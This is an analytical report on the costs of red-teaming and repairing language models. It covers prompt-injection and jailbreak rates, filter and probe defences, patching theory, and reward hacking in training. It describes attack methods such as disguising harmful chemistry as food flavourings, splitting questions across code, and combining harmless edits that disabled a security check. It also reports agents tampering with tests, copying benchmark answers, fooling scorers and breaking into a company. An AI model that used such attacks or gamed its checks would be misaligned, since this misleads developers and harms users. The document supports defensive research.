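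A model that has learned to beat one attacker may still lose to a different one. The best outside evidence comes from a newer set of attacks that Gray Swan gathered in early 2026, using new scenarios. Anthropic ran these attacks on its own and other companies' models for the Claude Opus 5 system card, the safety report published with the model. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The much stronger attacker used in training had made almost no difference on these attacks.

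Anthropic competes with the other companies whose models it tested, and it used their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. But OpenAI later got a similar result. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a 27.0% failure rate for Sol on a larger Gray Swan set.

The three GPT-5.6 models also rank differently on the two kinds of test. In August, OpenAI added their results against GPT-Red's indirect injections to its GPT-5.6 system card, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports those results.

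| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks: success per attempt | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks: success within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | not reported | 8.5% |

Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, looks slightly safer than Sol against GPT-Red but more than twice as vulnerable to Gray Swan's attacks. The differences in the GPT-Red column are small and could be noise, but anyone choosing between these models using only GPT-Red, the developer's own attacker, would have had no warning of this weakness.

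GPT-6 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI's approach. The company kept scaling up the GPT-Red method for this model, and the failure rate fell from Sol's by about 18-fold on GPT-Red's indirect attacks and about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, since one counts single attempts and the other counts 15, and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. But some of the improvement seems to carry over to attackers that the model didn't train against.

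### Anthropic's and Google's figures

Claude Opus 5 did much better than any OpenAI model on the smaller Gray Swan set, with a failure rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic has described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on this benchmark. The company hasn't published an account of its training as detailed as the one for GPT-Red, so it's hard to say what it did differently.

Anthropic also warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can make a model seem safer than it is, and it tests its models against attackers that adapt. For coding agents it uses Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. Those successes were spread over 13 scenarios, so an attacker who could make 200 attempts would have got through in about a third of the 40 scenarios.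 Adding a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 4. Without the filter, the previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in 23. The comparison between the models probably overstates Opus 5's improvement, because Shade had refined its coding attacks on an earlier group of models.

Robustness in one setting did not reliably predict robustness in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in a browsing test, where professional red-teamers had written the attacks. For Opus 5, the browsing figure was 3.70%. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, which check incoming content and outgoing actions, no attack succeeded against either model in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. By the same arithmetic as FAR.AI's lower bound on cost, that result is compatible with a true failure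 rate of up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat compared what the three companies publish and found that the Gemini 3 model card described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates. In August, Google's head of red teams wrote about automating the work in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, 2026), but did not say what it costs or how often it succeeds.

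### What the search costs

Wallace and colleagues say that training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they describe it as the largest documented safety training run. They don't give the amount in hours or dollars.

OpenAI does give a number for a different search, which looked for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts it at over 700,000 "A100e" GPU-hours, meaning the equivalent of that many hours on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. One chip would need about 80 years. OpenAI doesn't state a price, so any conversion to dollars needs an assumption. If an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, then

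700,000 GPU-hours × $1.50 per GPU-hour = $1.05 million

At $1 an hour the total would be $700,000, and at $2 it would be $1.4 million. Staff time comes on top.

OpenAI's million dollars isn't directly comparable to the $58 that FAR.AI spent per universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, or to the $14,200 lower bound for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is the cost of a whole campaign, and OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks the campaign found. The average would be $105,000 if it found ten and $1,050 if it found a thousand. A developer also has to keep looking after the first success, whereas an attacker can stop there. FAR.AI counted compliant answers as successes, while OpenAI measured how many hacking tasks in a benchmark called CyberGym an attacker could complete over hundreds of steps with all the safeguards running.

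With the best jailbreak from OpenAI's search, the model at first completed 10.0% of those tasks. After OpenAI added further safeguards, it completed none with the same jailbreak. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, which is more evidence that the jailbreak tax has nearly vanished for strong models.

The 0% applies to that one attack. The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each one, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block those jailbreaks, but the institute expects to find more like them. At $100 an hour, a day of testing by one expert costs $800. The testers had help that criminals lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the written reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block. Even so, a very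 large automated search evidently left flaws that a few skilled people with good information could find quickly.

Human red-teaming is also expensive at scale. VentureBeat notes that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours testing OpenAI's original GPT-5. At the same assumed $100 an hour, that is $500,000, close to the estimated price of the GPU search. The big difference is that human exercises, according to OpenAI, can't generate attacks in the volume and variety that training needs, whereas an attacker model can write new ones for as long as the developer pays for the computing.

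### Where the developer has the advantage

A developer's single search for flaws can protect every user of a model. If a million-dollar search improves a model that 100 million people use, the search costs one cent per person. Attackers also spread the cost of a search over many uses, but they lose the benefit once the developer closes the flaw.

The developer also starts earlier. Four private red-teaming organisations had access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month before it went on sale, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. An outside attacker can begin only on release day, has to work through an account that the developer can close, and usually learns only whether an attempt worked. A developer can also see how close a failed attempt came. If the defender's probability of running a hostile command rises from one in a million to one in a thousand between two attempts,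 GPT-Red can use that increase to improve its next attempt, while an outsider would see only that both had failed.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so attackers can't copy its methods directly. The company can also create attack scenarios with little extra work, by taking tasks it already uses to train its models and letting GPT-Red edit one email, file or web page during the task. As its models learn new kinds of work, OpenAI can turn those training tasks into new tests.

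Fabian makes a similar case for defenders of company networks, who know their own systems and can attack them with the same tools before attackers do. This head start may be short, since Fabian expects open-weight models to match the hacking abilities of August's best closed models within 6 to 12 months.

### Where the attacker has the advantage

Because attackers need only one attack to succeed, they can concentrate on whatever the developer's training covered least. During training, GPT-Red could alter only a single tool result or a limited set of files, so an attack that spreads its instructions over several emails may be of a kind the defenders haven't seen. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks that unfold over several messages, and on jailbreaks. The lighter training on jailbreaks may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its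 external filters, resisted them only about as well as GPT-5.5 did.

Security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. That seems right for models that read instructions and data as one stream of text, although a different design might avoid the problem.

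Unlike an attacker, a developer also has to keep the model useful. OpenAI reports that the GPT-Red training didn't harm GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities, presumably in part because the defenders were rewarded for finishing their tasks. Other safeguards show a trade-off between safety and usefulness. OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, but that they can also get in the way of legitimate users. In biology, the shift was toward usefulness. Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of a set of harmless requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, while its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

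Finally, an attacker model will exploit mistakes in the scoring as readily as weaknesses in the defender. In one case, the defender was told never to output certain symbols, and an attacker model asked it to reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack. Training on such errors teaches both models useless behavior, so developers who automate the search still have to pay to check the results.

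### Developers without a large budget

Most companies that build on AI can't pay for a training run like GPT-Red's, but they may not need one to find the easier flaws. Plain GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy data-theft scenarios when run in the same automated loop. The two AUTORISE searches in the previous section cost $116 in total. OpenAI's developer guide, *Red teaming*, recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool for running attack tests. Fabian suggests automating a manual exercise one piece at a time and connecting the pieces later.

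A company that builds on a large developer's model inherits whatever robustness that developer has paid for, so choosing a model is a security decision. Moving from Sol to Luna would save money on every request, but by Anthropic's figures it would raise an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts from 20.0% to 43.9%. The company can offset some of the added risk by limiting what its product may do without asking the user, which requires no training.

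Small developers that train and release their own models are in a harder position. They can buy or borrow attacks to test with, but they have to pay for the retraining themselves. If they publish the weights, attackers can also run a private copy, see its internal probabilities, and search it for flaws as long as they like without risking an account ban.

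## Why repairing a model differs from patching software

A maintainer can usually patch an ordinary software flaw by finding the lines that caused it, changing them, and rerunning the attack to confirm that it fails. A jailbreak can't be traced to specific lines because it depends on billions of parameters acting together, and the same parameters produce the model's useful answers. A developer can make the attack less likely to succeed or add a safeguard around the model to catch it. Either repair can miss a reworded attack or hinder users who mean no harm.

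Developers have five main ways to repair jailbreaks, prompt injections and flaws in the software around a model. For a reward hack, the usual repair is a better scoring rule. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers.

| Repair | Speed | Running cost | Coverage | Harm to legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Hours to days | Extra computing on every request | Known attacks and close variants; weaker against disguised text | Some harmless requests refused |
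| Monitors on internal signals | Days to weeks | Almost none | Similar to filters, but harder to evade with disguised text | Some harmless requests refused |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | None | Broad but hard to predict | Possible needless refusals or lost abilities |
| Narrower tool permissions | Minutes to hours | None, unless users have to approve actions | Every attack that needs the permission | Users lose a feature |
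| Application code | Hours to days, plus installation | Almost none | Every attack that passes through the repaired code | Small if the patch is precise |

### Filters and internal monitors

The quickest way to stop a new jailbreak is usually to train a filter to recognise it. In 2024, attackers often broke new defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested that developers should expect some jailbreaks to get through and concentrate on blocking each one quickly.

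Researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak on three models, including GPT-4o. For each kind, they took one successful example, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of it, and trained an input filter on the imitations along with harmless requests. Attack success fell by 99.6% on further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, with a small rise in needless refusals. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the filter was trained on the original examples alone and about 1.3% when it was trained on all the imitations.

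A developer can only respond to a jailbreak it notices, though. Peng and colleagues also point out that responding after the fact is a poor defence where one harmful answer can do great damage, since the filter improves only after someone has received that answer.

Anthropic put permanent filters on all of its model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters increased the computing the model needed by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

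Attackers found ways around these filters. Some split a harmful question across several functions in a program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, which looked harmless to a filter that checked the answer without the question.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed both weaknesses with a single filter that reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so they then worked on reducing the cost. In the next version, a cheap filter screened everything and passed about 10% to an expensive one. The final version replaced the cheap filter with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing an answer.

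The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model already computes. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

| System | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
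|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the old filters added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the final system adds about 0.8%. This is consistent with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. A developer that spends $100 million a year on running a model would spend about $1 million on filtering instead of $23.7 million.

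Refusals fell less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old filters refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. On a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day, a 0.05% rate means 50,000 refusals, although some of those would be real attacks.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also fairly thin. A high-risk flaw here is a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one. At the old filters' rate, they would have expected to find three or four in the same number of attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The reduction in cost is much better established.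 The filters cover only these weapons, so a developer that wants to block help with hacking has to train and test filters for that too.

### Retraining, permissions and application code

Retraining changes the model itself, so it adds no running cost and can stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It is also the least predictable repair. Training on GPT-Red's attacks, for example, made GPT-5.6 Sol very good at resisting GPT-Red but barely changed how often Gray Swan's attacks succeeded. Retraining can also undo earlier repairs. Majumdar and Chavan cite work by Qi and colleagues on how further training can disrupt a model's existing safety training.

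Removing a permission is quick, and it blocks every attack that needs that permission. If an email assistant can't send mail, hidden instructions can't make it forward a file, however they're worded. But sending mail may be the reason people bought the assistant. The developer can keep the feature and ask the user to approve each message. That takes time, and someone who sees the same question 20 times a day will probably stop reading it.

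Repairing application code is the most similar to ordinary patching. Ma and colleagues tested how well AI agents can write these repairs. They ran five repair programs, each with four models, on their 41 flaws that need a language model to act and 75 ordinary ones. A patch counted only if it blocked every version of the attack and left the program's normal functions working.

On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need the model to act and about 36.6% of ordinary flaws. A successful repair of the first kind cost between $0.07 and $10.11, about the same as for ordinary flaws. The first kind needed larger patches, with a median of 43 changed lines in the developers' own fixes, compared with 14 for ordinary flaws. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 53.7% of the first kind and 56.0% of ordinary flaws, so stronger models may close most of the gap, and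 much stronger models than those tested are now on sale.

Between about half and two thirds of the failures, depending on the repair program, were patches that met only one of the two requirements. Most of these kept the patched program working but let some version of the attack through, while the rest stopped the attack but broke something useful.

LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, had a model write database queries. An attacker could get the model to write a query with the command ATTACH, which can create files on the machine. An agent's patch rejected any query that contained dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The toolkit's developers instead set the database to deny the operation itself. Their fix works however the attacker phrases the request, even if the attacker completely fools the model.

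When a jailbreak produces only text, the developer has no equivalent place to put a repair. The harm is in the answer, so something has to judge what the answer means, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### When testing and repair would finish the job

If every repair is partial, it isn't obvious that a developer who keeps finding and repairing flaws will ever run out of them. Majumdar and Chavan work out conditions under which this would happen. They treat the flaws as a list of attacks and the developer's work as a series of rounds, with three requirements:

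- Every attack that still works has at least some minimum chance, ε, of discovery in each round.
- The developer really does repair each reported attack by the next round.
- Later updates preserve earlier repairs.

An attack then escapes discovery in one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and in t rounds in a row with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. If the list has N attacks, adding up their individual chances of survival gives a bound on the chance that any of them still works:

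P(T > t) ≤ N × (1 − ε)^t

Here T is the round in which the developer closes the last attack. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the work eventually finishes. It takes at most N/ε rounds on average, and the chance that it has finished is at least 1 − δ after

ln(N/δ) / ε rounds

With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the developer can be 95% sure of having finished after 991 rounds. The bound on the average, 100,000 rounds, is very loose here. Summing the first formula over all rounds, with each term capped at 1, gives a tighter bound of about 790 rounds.

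The number of attacks matters much less than how hard they are to find. Doubling the list to 2,000 attacks adds only about 70 rounds to the 991, while halving the chance of discovery doubles the number of rounds. A single attack that testers have almost no chance of finding can delay the whole process. Agents make each round cheaper, but that helps only if they can find the attack.

### What changes when the list of attacks grows

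The guarantee that repairs will eventually finish applies only if the list of flaws doesn't grow. But developers keep giving models longer prompts, new tools and new permissions, each of which makes new attacks possible.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that the developer still eventually repairs each individual attack, provided it has some minimum chance of discovery in every round after it becomes possible. If the list of attacks is fixed, the system is safe from all of them after the last repair. But if the list grows forever, the developer may never have repaired every attack on it, because there need not be a last repair.

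A developer who eventually closes every attack can still have many open at once. Suppose, for illustration, that ten new attacks become possible each round and each open attack has a 1% chance of being repaired per round. An attack then stays open for 100 rounds on average. The number of open attacks settles at around 1,000, because at that level the developer closes ten per round, as many as arrive, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

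The developer also has to keep testing for old weaknesses. Majumdar and Chavan show that the guarantee still holds if the chance of discovery falls over time, as long as the chances over all future rounds add up to infinity. If an attack has a 25% chance of discovery in the first round and the chance halves every round after that, the total is 50%, and the attack has a 58% chance of never being found. A team that tests hard at launch and then moves on to the next product could end up in roughly this position.

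### Repairs that cover a family of attacks

So far each repair has blocked one attack. But many attacks rely on the same weakness, and a repair that removes it blocks them all.

Suppose 1,000 attacks work, and testers find one of the 1,000 at random in each round, including those the developer has already repaired. The first round always turns up something new. When only one attack is left, it takes 1,000 rounds on average to hit it. With k attacks left the average wait is 1,000/k, so the expected total is

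1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 rounds

The last few attacks take up much of this time. The developer closes the first 500 in about 693 rounds, while the last ten take about 2,929.

If the 1,000 attacks fall into 20 families of 50, and one repair closes a whole family, the same reasoning applies to the families:

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72 rounds

The developer finishes about 100 times sooner without finding attacks any faster. If each repair had only a 50% chance of closing its family of attacks, and the developer could try again whenever that family turned up, the total would still be about 144 rounds.

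The families in this example are all the same size, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. If one family contained only a single attack, testers would need 1,000 rounds on average to find it. Repairing families removes the duplicates but doesn't help with weaknesses that testers rarely find.

### How well the conditions hold in practice

Testing of Anthropic's filters shows that an attack can be almost impossible for one group to find but not for another. In 569,000 attempts on the version with two ordinary filters, bounty testers found no single jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. More rounds of the same bounty programme might never have revealed them.

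The second condition, that reported flaws are really repaired, often fails because developers' fixes are too narrow. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of public jailbreaks, so they rewrote most of the ones they used. The underlying tricks still worked well on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the underlying weaknesses. They used an AI agent to attack Claude Code and Codex, two programs that let a model edit files and run commands, each with three different models. Before trying an attack, the agent had to write down why it expected the attack to work and what evidence would prove it wrong. In one case, six routine-looking edits to a settings file together removed a security check. The explanation was that individually harmless edits can be harmful together, so the matching repair is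 to check their combined effect.

The agent's 117 confirmed explanations fell into eight families, seven of which applied to the benchmark that Mao and colleagues used to test repairs. They wrote one patch per family, aimed at the condition that made those attacks possible. The patches together cut the average attack success rate from about 76% to 35%. The best general-purpose defence, a filter based on a language model, left it at about 49%.

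That is good evidence for repairing families, but it falls well short of showing that one repair closes a whole family, because more than a third of the attacks still worked. Attacks that used fictional stories or false signs of trustworthiness were the hardest to stop, with a success rate after patching about 33 percentage points higher than the others. This may be because a program can more easily check whether a user has authorised an action than tell whether a story is a pretext. Mao and colleagues replayed existing attacks rather than adapting them to the patches, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

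The record on keeping earlier repairs is mixed. With expert-designed candidates, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Their graders miss many real biology jailbreaks, so some of the ten may still work on Grok 4.5 at a rate slightly below the 75% threshold, but a fall from ten to zero suggests a real improvement. Whatever the developer did for biology didn't carry over to the other four domains, where Grok 4.5 had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and random search found more of them overall.

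Other developers have kept their gains. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or on the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, which Anthropic first deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Good repair therefore seems possible but slow.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing set of tests to catch repairs that stop working. Each new version of a filter has to block every attack on one list and allow every harmless request on another, so a filter that blocks everything fails. When a model's answers are partly random, one blocked attempt is weak evidence that a repair works. An attack has to fail about 300 times in a row before a developer can be 95% sure that it works less than 1% of the time. At 2 cents per attempt, testing 1,000 old attacks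 300 times each would cost $6,000 per release. A large developer can easily afford that, but the tests cover only known attacks.

### Downloaded copies

If a model's weights are public, the developer can't make any of these repairs to the copies people already have. It can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

For some flaws, releasing a fixed version of an open-weight model is much like patching ordinary software. A company that runs an open-weight email assistant wants protection from prompt injection, so it has good reason to install the new version, even if it does so slowly. A jailbreak is different because the person running the model is the attacker, and someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the version that provides it.

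Filters don't solve the problem either, since they are separate programs that the person running the model can leave out. Timm and colleagues note that attackers can also interfere directly with how an open-weight model produces its answers. For example, they can write the first words of a compliant reply and have the model continue from there. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. So the reusable jailbreak of Kimi K3.1 Pro will keep working as long as people keep copies of that model.

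Majumdar and Chavan's second condition fails completely for these copies. More testing may improve the next model, but it can't reduce the number of working attacks on the current one. It may help attackers if testers publish what they find.

### Delay as a cost of repair

A developer can avoid exposing users to a flaw by holding the model back until the repair is ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in November that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

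Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model to give researchers time to develop new protections. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Delaying a model's release to repair it can cost far more than the repair itself. If a new model would bring in a hypothetical $50 million a week more than the one it replaces, holding it back for six weeks would cost $300 million, nearly 300 times the estimated price of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Some of that money would still arrive later. But if competitors keep to their schedules, a model that would have led the market for 26 weeks might lead it for only 20.

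Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as purely a loss. They may have expected fewer costly accidents or been reacting to something else, so the rise doesn't show that the delay was harmless. It also hurts customers, including security teams that would have used the new model to find flaws in their own software. And pausing new releases doesn't repair the models already on sale.

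Delaying a model's release keeps outside attackers from exploiting its flaws in the meantime. The developer of a hosted model has to weigh this benefit against releasing sooner and repairing flaws as they turn up. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair flaws in copies it has already released, so a week of testing before release is worth more to it than to the developer of a hosted model.

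## Reward hacks, where the model itself finds the flaw

Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, so it can find reward hacks at no extra cost to the developer, who is already paying for the training. Finding a jailbreak does cost somebody extra money, because a person or an agent has to look for one.

In a typical training set-up, the model makes several attempts at each task and a program scores them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes training a small model for 400 steps with 256 attempts per step, or 102,400 in all. If one attempt in 10,000 tampered with the tests instead of solving the problem, a run of that size would produce the hack about ten times by chance. On a hard task, the hack may be the only attempt that scores, so training reinforces it at once. The attempt that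 finds the flaw also exploits it, so the developer has no time to fix the flaw in between.

A reward hack can give the developer a false measurement of the model as well as a worse model. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability, asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed a score of 81.4%. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' edit histories. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

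METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Interest in how a test is scored can even lead to harm outside the test. METR's August 2026 report, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a July incident in which agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. During the incident, OpenAI agents spent days trying to fool a test's scorer.

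The training score rises whether the model is learning the task or the hack, so the developer can't tell from the score which is happening. In experiments with a small neural network, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the share of accepted answers climbing while the share of correct ones eventually falls. To detect a hack, someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means.

Sometimes a single fix is enough to stop a reward hack. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes a model that learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the language model grading them to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a check on the style of the answers, and the hacking stopped in later runs.

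### Patching loopholes while training continues

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when every hack is patched and training continues. It uses written rules instead of code. Each of its 72 simulated environments gives the model a role, a set of regulations and a list of things that earn or lose points. In one, the model plays an airline passenger who earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving.

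Of the 72 environments, 32 are based on real regulations that once had loopholes, with the later amendments removed. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds so a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

In each round, the model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes six plans. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out each plan's outcome and score. A plan that violates an existing patch gets no reward. Among the rest, higher-ranked plans get more reward, and a plan that beats the best score so far gets a bonus. Gemini then writes a plain-English patch for each successful loophole, which is added to the rules Qwen is given in the next round. The ordinary runs lasted 10 rounds, or 60 plans.

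The model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, although nobody had told it to look for them. The same model found 42.81% when it was shown the growing list of patches but not trained, and 53.75% when all 60 plans were drawn at once. One plan for the airline passenger touched on nine of the ten loopholes in that environment.

Training's advantage was less consistent on the planted loopholes. In their original settings, training found 51.95% of them, compared with 44.15% for drawing 60 plans at once. In the invented worlds, training found 52.10%, compared with 60.60%. Liu and colleagues suggest that continued search helps more with real regulations because they have many interacting gaps, whereas a planted loophole is soon used up. That seems plausible, although the model may also have read about some of the real loopholes before the experiment.

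The researchers then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the environments based on real rules.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (from 0) | Real amendments rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
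| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The model found 219 loopholes, and the rules accumulated 198 patches, or about 0.9 per loophole, though the underlying gaps may have needed more. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had Gemini estimate the smallest number of independent rule changes that would close each loophole. Loopholes found through training needed about as many changes as those found by an evolutionary search, which mutates and combines plans without training the model. But the loopholes found through training survived markedly longer as the researchers added patches over five more rounds.

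Many loopholes still worked after they were patched because the patches targeted a plan's wording rather than its mechanism. In hidden-city ticketing, for example, a passenger buys a cheap ticket with a connection in the city they want to visit and skips the last flight. A hypothetical patch might ban plans to "skip a flight segment", but a later plan could recommend the same trick as "flexible connections" with hand luggage only. The trick works because the longer journey costs less than the shorter one, so a patch to the fares would remove the gain however the passenger described the trip. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of adaptation in the drug patent and credit card environments, where later plans complied with the patches' language but kept the same exploit.

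The patches still helped. Most environments reached their best score early, and in four of the five, no plan passed the checks in the final round. The count of 219 probably includes many versions of the same few ideas. Gemini wrote the patches, so a careful human regulator might have done better. The experiment is good evidence that patching one example at a time lets a mechanism survive, but weaker evidence about how long it would survive better patches.

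### Auditing the scoring before anyone uses it

A hack does its damage as soon as the model finds it during training, so the best time to look for one is before training starts. Several groups have now used AI agents to look for hacks in training environments and in the benchmarks developers use to measure models.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write wrong bug fixes that would still pass the tests. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an agent that studies a benchmark's scoring code and then writes a program to exploit it.

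Other audits look for any defect in a task, including tests that reject correct work. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for contradictions between each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software set-up. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses an agent to audit 168 benchmarks.

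| Audit | Checked | Found | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 tasks | 409 hackable (22%) | None in 49 checked by hand |
| Rajan | 49 tasks | 11 hackable (22.4%) | 3 of 14 flagged tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 benchmarks | 219 flaws | Ran the exploits; near-perfect scores on 9 of 10 |
| Tu and colleagues, science tasks | 102 tasks | 12 defects | The benchmark's authors confirmed all 12 |
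| Tu and colleagues, biology tasks | 50 tasks | 20 of 24 defects known to experts | Extra findings not judged |
| *Automated Benchmark Auditing* | 168 benchmarks | Critical issues in over 25.7% of tasks | Experts reviewed findings |

Tu and colleagues audited the 50 biology tasks with five models for under $15. Rajan's attacks and checks on 49 tasks cost $14.36. Both cost about 30 cents per task.

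The false alarms in Rajan's audit occurred because the attacker sometimes solved the problem by accident. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one. Rajan caught these cases by comparing each patch with the official fix and running both on the same inputs. When the attacker hadn't seen any of the official fix, 31% of its supposed exploits turned out to be that fix. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to separate hacks from legitimate solutions. Their clean result on 49 tasks is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

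A low hack rate may also mean that the attacker was weak. With a stronger model attacking, Rajan's figure for the same 49 tasks rose from 22.4% to 57.8%. Some of the patches counted as hacks may be legitimate alternatives to the official fix. If only the patches that gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report are counted, the rate rose from 8.2% to 21.8%. Either way, a developer who audits an environment once and keeps using it for stronger models will probably miss many hacks.

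Rajan also checked training data that other developers had used. Of 873 solutions that had passed their tests, a model reviewer judged 60, or 6.9%, to be wrong. One contained a special case for the exact input that the test checked. The audit cost $45.88, or about 5 cents per solution.

### Whether the repairs hold

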